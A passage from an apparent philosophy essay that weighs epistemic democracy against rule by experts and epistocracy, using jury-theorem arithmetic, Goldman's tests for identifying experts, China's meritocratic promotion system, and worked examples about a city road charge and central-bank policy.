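| Number of voters | Each right with probability 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 42% | 46% | 54% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 38% | 62% | 74% |
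| 10,001 | 2% | 16% | 84% | 98% |
| 100,001 | almost 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With 10,001 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.51, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If that probability is 0.49, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. A larger electorate would make the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

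A pollster needs about 9,600 responses to estimate a percentage to within one point either way, which is expensive but possible. The main obstacle is scoring the answers. She can find out how many residents think the charge is fair, but to score their answers she has to know whether it is fair. No survey can tell her that, so no survey measures competence about justice to within two percentage points. Williams quotes Estlund making this point in *Making truth safe for democracy*. Estlund worried that we don't know whether voters fall below the 0.5 threshold, not that they do, and that their competence "seems impossible to establish publicly without independent access to the truth".

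The comparison with Owen's panel is just as sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If he appoints nine experts who judge independently and are each right with probability 0.7, a majority of them is right about 90 per cent of the time. The panel is less reliable than a majority of 10,001 voters if the voters' competence is 0.51, but more reliable if it is 0.505. So the sign of *d*, the panel's advantage over the referendum, can depend on half a percentage point of voter competence, which nobody has measured. Owen also needs evidence for his 0.7, and on questions of fairness he too lacks an agreed set of correct answers to test his experts against.

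One response is to measure something close to competence about justice. William Berger and Adam Sales, whose work Williams discusses, used survey data on American presidential elections since 1980 and found that voters chose the candidate who was better for economic growth more often than not. By their model, if voters had judged the economy at random, a different candidate would have won the popular vote in at least five elections. They treat growth as a stand-in for the right choice because nearly all voters want it. Williams accepts that this may show competence about growth. But in some elections other considerations outweigh growth, so people who vote well on the economy may be choosing the wrong candidate. In others, the candidate who is better for growth is the right one for unrelated reasons. To know how often either happens, Berger and Sales would need to know which candidates were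 right.

The independence condition raises a different problem. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other in the booth, but the *Jury Theorems* entry points out that voters can be correlated without influencing each other. If most residents have read the same traffic forecast and the forecast is wrong, they will tend to be wrong together. A theorist can try to repair this by asking only whether voters are independent given their shared evidence, and they may well be. But when that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between the two conditions, because an assumption that makes one plausible usually makes the other implausible.

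A newer version of the theorem avoids the tension by assuming less about voters' competence. Voters may be incompetent on some questions, provided that each level of competence above one half is at least as common as the level equally far below one half. Larger groups are still more reliable, but they no longer become infallible. Their reliability approaches the share of questions on which the shared facts point voters towards the truth, plus half the share on which the facts point neither way.

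Like Estlund's example of voters who do better than chance on only some questions, this theorem supports moderate reliability. But Marta now has to say how often the available evidence misleads people about what is just, and to count those occasions she would need to know what was just.

### Trojan horses

Williams thinks even a democracy with good voters can go wrong because of its surroundings. He takes the idea from the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who studied why policies that work in one country fail in another. Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers cash to improve their children's welfare and succeeded largely because clinics could monitor the children's nutrition. Thirty countries copied it, and many of the later programmes failed for lack of such clinics. Cartwright calls the clinics a "support factor" and conditions that stop a policy from working "derailers".

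Williams's main example of a derailer in politics is the Trojan horse, a self-interested proposal presented as a demand of justice to win over sincere people. Suppose a company that owns car parks in the city centre pays for a campaign against the road charge, with posters showing tired nurses driving home at dawn. There are 10,001 voters, each with a 0.51 probability of being right, and the charge is the right policy. The posters mislead 500 of these voters, whose probability of being right falls to 0.11. Average competence drops to 0.49, and the probability of a correct majority falls from about 98 per cent to about 2 per cent.

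Ines believes the argument on the posters and has been making it herself. If the charge is unfair to night workers, the company has spread a true belief for a bad reason and made the voters more competent. So to identify the damage, Marta needs to know whether the posters' implied claim about fairness was true, as well as who paid for them.

Williams infers that the margin between a reliable democracy and an unreliable one is very small, since epistemic democrats should assume only that voters do slightly better than chance. This doesn't quite follow. The theorem requires an average competence of only 0.51, but actual voters might average 0.6, and the company would then have to deceive about a fifth of them that badly to bring the average below one half. His example does show that nobody can say how far a given electorate's average competence is from one half.

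Williams applies the point to the Brexit referendum. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who use the jury theorem to defend epistemic democracy, suggest that campaign lies may have produced the wrong result, such as Vote Leave's misleading claims about what Britain paid for EU membership and how the money could go to the health service. Williams agrees that if many voters believed such claims, we have some reason to doubt the vote. But he adds that the lies may have had less effect than people suppose, and that voters may have chosen correctly despite them, or even because of them, if a false claim happened to offset another mistake. He concludes that nobody can tell whether the lies led voters to the wrong decision without first knowing whether Britain should have left.

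He is right about the verdict on Brexit, but "some reason to doubt" matters more than he suggests. Suppose two cities hold similar referendums, but far more voters in one hold plainly false beliefs. Most people would expect that city to decide worse, even if they disagreed about the right policy. We can sometimes use inputs to rank two procedures even if we can't use them to measure how reliable each one is. This helps most when the procedures differ in a single respect, but Marta's referendum and Owen's panel differ in nearly every respect.

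Other epistemic democrats rely more on discussion than on counting votes. Hélène Landemore appeals to Lu Hong and Scott Page's "diversity trumps ability" theorem, which holds that a group of people who think differently can often solve a problem better than a group of very clever people who think alike. As Williams describes it, the theorem assumes that useful problem-solving methods are scattered among the members, that together they have those the problem requires, and that they are competent enough to discuss them effectively. Good methods then spread from those who have them to those who don't. But misleading slogans can spread through the same discussions, and an observer would again need some idea of the right answer to tell which had spread.

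### Whatever the truth is

A substantive epistemic argument judges a procedure against some account of what the right decisions are. What Estlund calls a formal epistemic argument tries to avoid disputes over that account by showing that "whatever the truth is, this process has certain tendencies to ascertain it" (Estlund 2008, *Democratic Authority*, quoted in Williams). Estlund deliberately assumes little about moral truth. He assumes that some things are just and others unjust, whatever anyone thinks about them, without first saying which.

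There are good arguments of this form. A medical researcher can prefer a trial that assigns patients to treatments at random over one in which doctors choose who gets the drug, without knowing whether the drug works. The jury theorem also has this form, but in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* Estlund sees "fatal obstacles" to applying it to democracy. He relies instead on the ordinary use of intelligence in discussion, and he claims only modest reliability for the result.

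Estlund's approach partly avoids the circularity. An argument of the form "if enough voters are competent, sincere and independent, the majority will probably be right" doesn't depend on a disputed view of what is right, and Williams counts its rigour as a virtue of epistemic democracy. But he thinks we don't know whether any actual electorate meets those conditions. A medical researcher can check that she assigned patients at random without knowing whether the drug works, but Marta has no comparable way to check that voters are competent about fairness.

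Perhaps discussion is more like randomisation than like competence. People who talk things over correct each other's arithmetic, supply facts the others lacked and notice contradictions, which should help whatever the truth is. Gaus, in *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, asks how we could test whether democracy is the best way to find the truth, and by what mechanism it is supposed to find it. Discussion is a reasonable answer to the second question, but it does not supply a test.

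People can also reason well and still be wrong. Siscoe imagines a democracy whose citizens deliberate openly and have excellent reasons for their political beliefs, but choose badly because a demon controls everything they experience. He thinks this undermines arguments that citizens will make better decisions because they have better reasons.

The objection is less fanciful than the demon makes it look. If the car-park company owned a city's only newspaper, residents might reason impeccably from what they read and still reach the wrong conclusion. Siscoe considers the reply that democrats need only claim reliability in the actual world, where no demon is at work, but finds it unappealing because it makes the case for democracy depend on circumstances. That seems acceptable, since most claims about institutions depend on circumstances. But Marta then needs evidence that her city's circumstances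 are favourable, and can no longer rely on a tendency to find the truth whatever it is.

Owen can also make formal arguments, for example that professional training and hostile review catch errors in a forecast whatever the right forecast turns out to be. He is as entitled to use such arguments for the panel as Marta is to use them for the referendum, and someone still has to weigh the two sets against each other.

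### Adjusting both together

Chemists also tried the outcomes-first solution, testing their thermometers against the boiling point of water, which they took as known. Williams argues that this was insecure because impurities can raise the boiling point, and a thermometer that is right at 100 degrees may be wrong at 50. He has parallel doubts about judging democracies by whether they avoid disasters that everyone fears, such as famine. People disagree about which events count as such disasters, and a government that avoids them may still do badly at everything else.

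He prefers the coherentist solution, which he takes from Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that fluids expanded when things felt hotter, and built instruments that showed the expansion. Then they made a numerical scale with the boiling point of water as a fixed point. With better instruments they discovered that the boiling point varied more than they had thought, and switched to the temperature of steam. At each stage they used a fallible instrument to correct the beliefs they had used to build it.

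Williams suggests that in politics, people could combine expert research on how an election went with expert research on what the government then did. Someone might start out thinking that the last election was reliable and that the war that followed was justified. If researchers then show that the case for the war rested on falsehoods, she may decide that the war was wrong and the election less reliable than it seemed, or she may re-examine the research. She continues until her judgements fit together.

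Goodin and Estlund suggest that jury-theorem democrats can presume voters are competent until there is reason to think otherwise, and can look for signs of trouble in the vote itself. By the arithmetic they applied to a 60–40 result, a 98 per cent majority means that the average voter has either a 0.98 or a 0.02 chance of being right. Neither is plausible, so voters were probably copying one another. If white voters went one way and black voters the other, their votes probably reflected race rather than judgements about justice. Williams replies that such signs can reveal copying or insincerity but can't show whether there was enough of it to spoil the result. He also sees no more reason to presume that ordinary people are competent in politics than in mechanical engineering.

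Williams thinks coherence is the most attractive of the three approaches, though he leaves open whether it is attractive all things considered. One difficulty is that research about a democracy can change it, whereas a thermometer reads the same whether or not chemists trust it. Citizens who hear that their elections work badly may take less trouble over their votes, which would make the elections work worse. So the research has to convince the public, who may reasonably worry that researchers have careers and funders to protect.

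Coherence also requires some judgements that everyone already accepts. Suppose the referendum and Owen's panel, judging independently, agree on 82 questions out of a hundred. We would expect that if each were right 90 per cent of the time, but also if each were wrong 90 per cent of the time, because two bad judges choosing between the same two options will mostly make the same mistakes. The chemists could rule out the possibility that their thermometers read backwards because they had all agreed, before anyone had a thermometer, that boiling water was hotter than ice. Political coherentists need similar prior agreement about some decisions, and they won't get it from the road charge.

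Williams remarks that the evaluation problem is significant for epistocrats as well as for epistemic democrats. He concludes that, in a dispute between the two, the democrat doesn't have to prove that democracy is reliable. She only needs evidence that supports her assumptions better than it supports the epistocrat's rejection of them, or that favours democracy in a direct comparison. Marta therefore has less to prove, but she still needs evidence about *d*.

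### If someone could check the vote, why hold it?

Under the coherentist solution, Marta would ask experts to judge whether the city's referendums produce good decisions. Owen will then want to know why people who can judge that shouldn't make the decisions themselves.

The legal theorist Hans Kelsen raised a version of this worry in 1955 about the doctrine that democracy presupposes a common good people can objectively ascertain. "If it were correct," he wrote, "democracy would not be possible." Peter develops this thought in her authority dilemma. If a decision is legitimate only when it is correct, she argues, someone must be entitled to say which decisions are correct, or nobody could tell which are legitimate. But if someone is entitled to say, a vote is as redundant as a vote on whether the bridge is stable, and the case for holding it can't be epistemic.

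Peter thinks that Estlund's epistemic proceduralism faces the same dilemma, even though it allows incorrect decisions to bind citizens. It still requires a procedure that all reasonable citizens can accept as about the most accurate available. If the procedure counts as the most accurate because they can accept it, accuracy no longer has anything to do with an independent truth. If it instead tracks an independent truth better than its rivals, someone has to be in a position to know that, which leads back to the dilemma.

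Peter sees one way to defend the jury theorem. A democrat could invoke it only where nobody knows the correct decision, so that no individual or small group has a better claim to be believed. Peter bases her own procedural case for democracy on similar circumstances. But the theorem requires voters to be right more often than wrong, and nobody can establish that they are without being able to tell which decisions are correct.

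The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because people can check a decision afterwards even if they couldn't have made it correctly beforehand. A pathologist can discover at an autopsy whether an earlier scan gave the right diagnosis, but by then it is too late to guide treatment. Similarly, the city's air monitors will show in two years whether the charge reduced exhaust fumes, and people can then score both the voters and the panel on their predictions. The readings won't settle the question of fairness, though, because Ines and Paul may still disagree about what the city owes to people who work nights.

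Peter's dilemma is also a bigger problem for Marta than for Owen. If somebody could check the panel's decisions, the city might let that person decide instead, which would still be rule by experts. If nobody could check them, Owen would have no better evidence for his panel than Marta has for her referendum.

### Hannon's reply

Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, reads the dilemma as a challenge to show that democratic procedures are reliable without assuming controversial answers to political questions. He thinks the dilemma fails because this can be done in principle. The philosopher Richard Rorty held that nobody can aim at something they couldn't recognise once they had it. Hannon replies that a democracy can aim at the truth without being able to tell when it has found it.

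It seems a procedure can aim at right decisions even when people dispute what those are, but showing that it usually reaches them requires checking at least some of its results. Hannon accepts that epistemic democrats need such checks and suggests several. One is to see how governments handle things that nearly everyone fears, such as famine. Another is to test procedures outside politics, on problems with clear answers, and then extend the findings to problems without them.

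Hannon's main example of such a test is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about 15 per cent of people solve it alone, but after group discussion the figure can reach 80 per cent. Hannon takes this as support for a political system with widespread discussion. He admits that what works on a logic puzzle may not work in politics, but he treats this as a reason for caution rather than proof that the project is incoherent. Williams is less willing to move from facts to values, and says that neither democrats nor epistocrats should infer that people are reliable about justice because they are reliable about facts. The experiment is also of limited help to Marta, because it shows the benefit of group discussion, and Owen's nine experts can talk to each other too.

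Hannon also borrows the political theorist Felix Gerlsbeck's suggestion that we ask whether a decision got us out of a bad situation rather than whether it was the best one available. If everybody agrees that growth is too slow, a stimulus package and a tax cut might both help, and people can recognise the improvement while disagreeing about which would have been better. Ines and Paul might similarly agree that the city's air was bad and is now better. Such agreement is useful evidence that a procedure does well enough, but it is less useful for judging whether another procedure would have done better. Ines also thinks the cleaner air came with a new injustice, so she may not agree that the city is better off overall.

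Hannon's last kind of evidence comes from minipublics, which are small panels of randomly chosen citizens who discuss a policy with a moderator's help. Researchers who survey the members before and after find that they learn more about the issue and often understand opposing arguments better. The surveys test factual knowledge, so researchers don't have to decide which policy is right. Critics object that a moderated discussion among a hundred people is very unlike a national election, and Hannon answers that this may be a reason to give minipublics more power. He also says that such evidence shows how to assess a procedure, but that epistemic democrats still have to show that real democracies succeed.

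The uncertain step is from knowledge to good decisions. Hannon reports that researchers presume people's views are more likely to be true as they become better informed. That presumption is sensible for questions about exhaust fumes but more doubtful for questions about fairness. Ruth believes something very similar. If better-informed people tend to have truer political views, residents who pass her test should on average vote better than those who fail it. So if Marta relies on minipublics to show that discussion improves decisions, she gives Ruth a main premise of the argument for excluding people.

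## Do experts in power escape these two problems?

Owen could accept all these objections to referendums and think they support his case. If nobody can show that voters are competent, the city has more reason to rely on people whose competence it can show. Democracies already do this when they let central banks set interest rates, regulators approve medicines and judges interpret constitutions.

The case for delegating such decisions rests partly on knowledge and partly on motive. A government facing an election may want cheap borrowing before the vote, even if it raises prices later. A central banker with a fixed term has less reason to want it, even if she knows no more economics than the finance minister. A legislature can also give an appointed body one stated task, such as keeping inflation near 2 per cent, and anyone can look up whether inflation stayed there, whereas Marta has no measure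 that clear for a referendum.

In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) counts central banks and the European Commission as epistocratic institutions inside democracies, on a broad definition. He thinks a good political decision has to be rational, choosing effective means to its end, and impartial, favouring nobody for morally arbitrary reasons. Appointed experts might choose means better than voters do and still be more biased, because they don't have to answer to everyone their decisions affect.

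Two defenders of political meritocracy would give selected leaders power over much more than interest rates. Daniel Bell, a political theorist who taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours elections for local government and selection by merit at the top of very large countries. In ChinaFile's *Is There a China Model?* he argues that people in a small community understand the issues and know the candidates' characters, whereas at higher levels of government the issues are more complex and mistakes are more serious. Bell (2017), in *Assessing China's Political System*, adds that an elected leader with no political experience will make beginner's mistakes. He wants leaders who have already governed well at lower levels.

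Patten's *Democracy or Hierarchy?* describes a mixed system proposed by the Confucian philosopher Tongdong Bai, in which voters might elect local governments and a lower house, while examinations or experience would determine who sits in an upper house. Wall's *Natural Aristocracy, Instrumentalism, Equality and Excellence* (2022) quotes Bai's guideline that people's share in political decisions should depend on how likely they are to decide soundly and in the public interest. That is a claim about reliability, so it needs the same kind of support as Marta's claim.

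### What Ines owes the panel

Suppose Owen gets his panel, with eleven experts who judge independently and are each right with probability 0.7. The panel decides by majority, so it is right whenever at least six members are:

*r* = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*), summed from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11, ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* members out of eleven. The panel approves the road charge. Ines gave the charge a 20 per cent chance of being right, and by Bayes' rule she should now give it about 75 per cent. A referendum with a reliability of 0.6 would have raised her estimate only to 27 per cent. Owen argues that the panel is much more reliable than such a referendum, so he has to expect its opponents to change their minds much more often.

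Suppose they don't, and a year later many porters, shopkeepers and economists who have read the panel's report still oppose the charge. On average, their confidence in it has risen from 20 per cent to 25, so they are treating the panel as right about 57 per cent of the time. Owen can say that they are stubborn or have misunderstood the forecasts, and he may be right about some of them. But Marta could say the same about people who still oppose a referendum result, and the convergence constraint concerns reasonable opponents.

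Owen can fairly point out that people defer to some experts. Hardly anyone argues with astronomers about the date of an eclipse, including people who couldn't calculate it themselves. So the constraint doesn't count against experts as such, but it suggests that informed people don't know panels on road charges to be reliable in the way they know astronomers to be.

Experts often don't defer to each other either. If the panel splits 7–4, a dissenter who began with an open mind and thinks her colleagues are as reliable as she is should put the probability that the majority is right at about 93 per cent. Yet members of central banks' rate-setting committees regularly vote against their colleagues, and judges publish long opinions arguing that the majority of their court got the law wrong. A dissenter may think her colleagues have all relied on the same bad model. If she is right, the panel's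 reliability is well below 0.92. Or she may agree with their forecasts but care more than they do about unemployment, in which case the committee was not answering a purely technical question. A judge may also want to preserve an argument for a later court, but she usually believes the argument too.

Convergence is even harder to observe where people can't dissent safely. Bell cites surveys that consistently find widespread support in China for the ideal of political meritocracy. But he agrees with his critic Jean-Marc Coicaud that carefully controlled polls can't show whether people endorse the system, and he proposes a referendum on it. The same difficulty affects individual policies, because if opponents fall silent out of fear, nobody can tell whether they have changed their minds.

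### Choosing an expert without being one

Owen still has to justify the figure of 0.7. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studies the problem the city faces when it tries to check that figure. He asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and he considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

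A novice usually can't check an expert's premises. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. But he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The test therefore works poorly for politicians, because debating is part of their job.

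Counting experts is risky for a different reason. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. She can fail this condition without always agreeing with him. If she would agree 80 per cent of the time whether he was right or wrong, a novice should ignore her opinion.

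Owen's experts may fail it to some degree because they all use the same traffic data, like voters who have all read one forecast. Suppose the data are good on four questions out of five, where each expert is right with probability 0.8, and misleading on the fifth, where each is right with probability 0.3. The average expert is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the panel is right only about 81 per cent of the time, not 92, and Ines should move only to about 51 per cent. Shared habits of thought could have the same effect. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

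Credentials depend on the judgement of the people who award them. They work well enough when the city wants to know whether someone understands traffic models. But if residents doubt that transport economists have any special insight into fairness, a doctorate awarded by other transport economists won't reassure them.

Evidence of bias is more useful. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. People can use this test in politics even when they disagree about the right policy. Ines and Paul, for example, could both discount the advice of a panel member who owned shares in the company supplying the cameras for the road charge. The test is less helpful when a whole profession shares a bias, or when the experts on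 both sides have something to gain.

Goldman thinks past records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. In 2001 ordinary people couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that this person has a way of knowing these things that she lacks. She can do the same with a mechanic whose repairs keep working. Verified experts can then train others and vouch for them.

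Of the five tests, only this one could give Owen a number like 0.7. It works best when people can see the result early and agree on what would count as success, and political questions vary greatly in both respects:

| Question | What people can later observe | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bridge carry its load? | Whether it stands | Very little |
| Will a road charge reduce exhaust fumes? | Air readings before and after | How much of the change the charge caused |
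| Should the central bank raise interest rates? | Inflation and unemployment | What would have happened otherwise, and how much jobs matter compared with prices |
| Did the court read the constitution correctly? | Whether later courts follow the ruling | Almost everything |

Goldman's examples also have many possible answers, so a correct one is unlikely to be luck. A doctor chooses among thousands of medicines, but many political choices are closer to yes or no. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, so about three in a hundred guessers will have perfect records by luck.

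Even when the result is clear, nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. Richardson (2020), in *Democracy, Epistocracy, and the Epistemic Problems of Politics*, argues that for this reason even informed voters acting in good faith could mistake errors for successes, and that restricting the electorate wouldn't help. If a medicines regulator approves a dangerous drug, for example, the harm may come to light, but if it refuses a good one, no one can say which of the patients who die of their illness the drug would have saved. A regulator that refused nearly everything could therefore look very safe.

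Richardson's remedy is to divide problems up and try different solutions in different places. That would suit road charges, since one city could introduce a charge while a similar city waited. It would help a central bank much less, because the bank sets one interest rate for a whole economy.

### Promotion by results in China

Bell's proposal in effect makes Goldman's test of past records part of a constitution. Officials start by governing a small place, and those who perform best are promoted to govern larger ones. This is the strongest feature of his case, because it seems to select officials by their results rather than by guesses about their wisdom.

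It worked best when people agreed about what the results should be. Bell says that in the 1980s and 1990s there was widespread consensus in China on reducing poverty, mainly through economic growth. Heavy pollution and a wide gap between rich and poor followed, and he accepts that what counts as successful performance "is no longer straightforward". Judged by a growth target, an official who doubled a province's output and ruined its rivers should be promoted, but many people downstream would disagree. Patten makes the same point against Bai, who mentions growth as one of the relevant results. How much growth is worth compared with other goals is one of the things a political system has to decide, so it is "question-begging" to assume the answer when comparing systems.

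Outsiders also can't see how officials are chosen. The Communist Party's Organization Department selects China's leaders, and its minister once described to Bell how it had filled one senior post. Candidates were nominated, took written and oral examinations, and were inspected for performance and virtue. The winner then needed the support of at least eight of twelve ministers. But Bell says it is still unclear why some candidates rise above others who seem equally qualified. When he asked an official in Shanxi province why the process couldn't be more open, the official asked whether Bell's university held its hiring discussions in public. It didn't, and Bell now accepts that selecting the best people requires some secrecy. The comparison is weaker than he allows, since anyone can read what a university's professors publish and judge whether it chose well.

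Wall, who is sympathetic to meritocracy, concedes that competence to rule is more open to challenge than competence at playing the flute. A ruler has to know what is good for the community, care about it, and have the skill to bring it about. Bell appeals to this skill in answering research suggesting that loyalty and hierarchy matter more than merit at the top of Chinese politics. He says these studies usually define merit as economic growth, whereas senior leaders also need the ability to win people over. In his view, having many political friends is therefore a good sign, and the importance of patronage may indicate that the meritocracy is working well.

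Patten predicts the same pattern for the opposite reason. He expects loyalty to the person or body that selects the elite to become the main qualification, because the selector has enormous power. If both Bell and Patten expect officials to rise through loyalty, the fact that officials do rise this way doesn't favor either view. Bell needs other evidence that the loyal officials are also the able ones, and the department's word isn't enough.

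In his review of Bell's *The China Model* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bai warns against tying a proposal too closely to the apparent success of China's present regime. He says his own model, which he draws mostly from the ancient Confucian thinker Mencius, is insulated from that regime's ups and downs. But this also deprives him of evidence, since he can't cite China's successes in support of his upper house if the country's failures don't count against it.

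Bai might instead appeal to people's satisfaction with their government. In the symposium where Patten's essay appeared, Sungmoon Kim reports Bai's view that ordinary people can say whether they are satisfied but can't work out which policies will satisfy them. Their reports would be useful evidence because they don't depend on a theory of good policy. The same reports would be equally useful to Marta, who could say that elections collect them regularly and let people act on them.

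### Predicting people whose ideas differ

Jeffrey Friedman's *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) challenges experts' ability to choose means, where their claim looks strongest. *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory* (Gunn 2021) sets out the argument. Technocrats need to know how widespread a problem is, what causes it, which remedies work and what those remedies cost. Most remedies are laws intended to change behaviour, so technocrats have to predict how people will respond. People's responses depend on how they interpret the law, and they interpret it using ideas they have picked up in different places. Friedman calls this variety of ideas "ideational heterogeneity".

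One driver may expect the next council to scrap the road charge, so she keeps her old van. Another may expect it to spread to the suburbs, so he sells his car. An economist could know the charge and both drivers' incomes without knowing what either of them expects.

Owen might reply that insurers predict how many drivers will crash without knowing what any of them is thinking. Friedman answers that people get their ideas from one another and from particular sources, so differences in their ideas aren't random and forecasting errors needn't cancel out. If a popular radio host convinces half the city that the charge won't last, thousands of drivers will deviate from the forecast in the same direction.

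Friedman doesn't conclude that voters would do better than experts. He uses "technocrat" for anyone who tries to solve social problems through policy, including ordinary citizens. He argues that many citizens think the solutions are obvious and judge politicians mainly by their intentions. Experts are more aware that a policy can backfire. But people who know a lot about a subject tend to accept new information that fits what they already think and dismiss the rest, so Friedman expects experts to be more dogmatic. He calls the choice between citizens and experts a Hobson's choice, and says nobody can know whether technocrats' mistakes will outweigh the good they do.

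Friedman would rather give people the means to leave situations that make them unhappy, such as a bad job, which he calls "exitocracy". It is easier for people to tell whether their own situation makes them unhappy than to decide what would suit everyone. Gunn reports Jonathan Benson's objection that the state would still have to predict how people would respond to the taxes that paid for this. Friedman accepts this but thinks the state would have fewer such predictions to make.

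Other critics doubt that people's ideas differ so much. According to Gunn, Robert Reamer argues that a shared language makes people's ideas more alike, and Oscar Larsson says the same of shared social structures. Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, objects to Friedman's broad definition of technocracy, which he thinks obscures other sides of democratic politics. Zeynep Pamuk asks for evidence of how much trouble differences in ideas cause. Her criticism matters most for Owen, because Friedman describes a way for forecasts to fail without showing how often they do. If the city tried the charge for six months and traffic fell by about as much as the panel had predicted, Owen would have a good answer to Friedman, at least about road charges.

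### Experts for means, citizens for ends

Owen's best reply is to propose a smaller role for the panel. Citizens would decide what they wanted, such as cleaner air, and the panel would decide only how to get it. Disagreement about fairness would no longer count against the panel, because it wouldn't decide questions of fairness. The city could judge the panel by whether it achieved the citizens' aims.

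This reply can't help Bell or Bai much, since the leaders they have in mind would also set goals. Bell agrees that politics in peaceful, prosperous and pluralistic societies is partly about choosing goals, and that only in special circumstances, such as war, is it mainly about means.

Friedman thinks the reply gives experts too much power if it works. If social scientists know better than everyone else how to achieve the public's aims, then the public has no legitimate part in choosing policies, which Gunn reports as the "fundamental dilemma" of democratic technocracy. A road charge is a means to cleaner air, so on a strict reading the city should never have voted on it, and the same would be true of most of what parliaments debate.

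Experts may also bring in their own values. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that what people offer as expert opinion often contains elements from outside the expert's field, including values. An economist who says that the city "should" introduce the charge has made a forecast and also decided that the benefits are worth the cost to Ines.

Central banks are a good test, because their aims are about as clear as political aims get. Suppose a central bank wants to bring inflation down from 5 per cent to 2, and can raise interest rates either sharply or gradually. One percentage point of extra inflation for a year is one inflation unit, and one percentage point of extra unemployment for a year is one unemployment unit. The bank's economists forecast that the sharp rise will lead to 2 inflation units and 4 unemployment units, and the gradual rise to 5 inflation units and 2 unemployment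 units.

The economists can't choose between the plans without knowing how much unemployment matters. Let *w* be the number of inflation units that people would accept to avoid one unemployment unit. Then

cost of the fast plan = 2 + 4*w*

cost of the slow plan = 5 + 2*w*

The fast plan is better if *w* is below 1.5, and the slow plan is better if it is above. If citizens settled on a value for *w*, the bank could use it to calculate which plan is better. In this case, the citizens' choice of ends would be separate from the bank's choice of means, as Owen hopes.

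Real mandates don't set *w*, however. American law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The European Central Bank has to put price stability first, but its officials still decide how quickly to bring inflation back to target, which is the choice between the fast plan and the slow one.

Forecasts also affect the choice, and economists disagree about them. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, even denies that there is any uncontroversial social-scientific knowledge. Suppose a second group of economists thinks the fast plan will raise unemployment by only 3 units. On that forecast, the fast plan is better for anyone whose *w* is below 3. A committee member with a *w* of 2 would vote for the slow plan on the first forecast and the fast plan on the second.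 If she votes for the fast plan, an outsider can't tell whether she expects fewer job losses or minds them less, so it is hard to check whether a committee has kept to choosing means.

Citizens would also have trouble fixing *w* in advance, because what they want depends partly on which outcomes are possible. They might want one value if most of the job losses fell on people who would soon find work, and another if they fell on young builders who might be unemployed for years. They might also care whether inflation was eating into pensioners' savings or reducing the value of people's debts. To choose sensibly, they would need the economists to tell them what each plan was likely to do to whom.

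Suppose the bank chooses the fast plan, inflation falls on schedule and unemployment rises by as much as the economists predicted. The economists have then earned some trust as forecasters of the fast plan's effects. But whether it was the right plan still depends on *w*, and nobody has seen what the slow plan would have done.

Experts still have a good claim to authority over conditional forecasts, which are statements about what will probably happen if the bank or the city takes a particular action. The city could ask Owen's panel how far the road charge would reduce exhaust fumes, how many night workers would have to pay it and what an exemption for them would cost. It could then publish the answers and hold Marta's referendum.

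## Can incompetent voters be identified without taking sides?

Ruth would accept most of that plan. She also wants a referendum, and she would be glad to have the panel's forecasts published before it. But she would allow only residents who passed her test to vote.

Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the best-known recent defence of schemes like hers. In a draft of its first chapter, printed in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?* (2016), he says that epistocrats need to argue only that incompetent people should not have power over everyone else, a weaker claim than that experts should be in charge. He also admits that any comparison with democracy is speculative, because nobody has tried the most promising versions of epistocracy.

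### Five ways of giving knowledge more weight

Ruth's scheme is what Brennan calls restricted suffrage, in which people can vote and stand for office only if they show they are competent or well informed. Plural voting is Mill's scheme of giving extra votes to more competent people. Under an epistocratic veto, an ordinary democratic body makes the laws. A council of highly knowledgeable people can reject a law, such as a road charge, but can't introduce one.

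Brennan calls a fourth scheme "government by simulated oracle". Everyone votes, and at the same time takes a quiz on basic political knowledge and gives details such as income, race and sex. As Gibbons (2022) explains in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, statisticians would use the answers to estimate what the same population would have wanted if everyone had been fully informed.

These schemes can give different results in the same city. Suppose a fifth of the adults work nights, and that a quarter of the night workers and half of the other adults would pass Ruth's test. Among night workers, 40 per cent of those who would pass support the road charge, compared with 20 per cent of those who would fail. Among the other adults, the figures are 60 and 50 per cent.

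| Scheme | Whose opinions count | Support for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Universal suffrage | Everyone's, equally | 49% |
| Plural voting | Everyone's, with a second vote for those who pass | 52% |
| Restricted suffrage | Only those who pass | 58% |
| Simulated oracle | Everyone's, as if they had all passed | 56% |

The charge loses under universal suffrage but wins under the other three systems. Its support is highest under restricted suffrage, partly because only one in nine of those who pass works nights. The simulated oracle restores night workers to a fifth of the electorate, but it assumes that night workers who failed would think like those who passed if they knew more.

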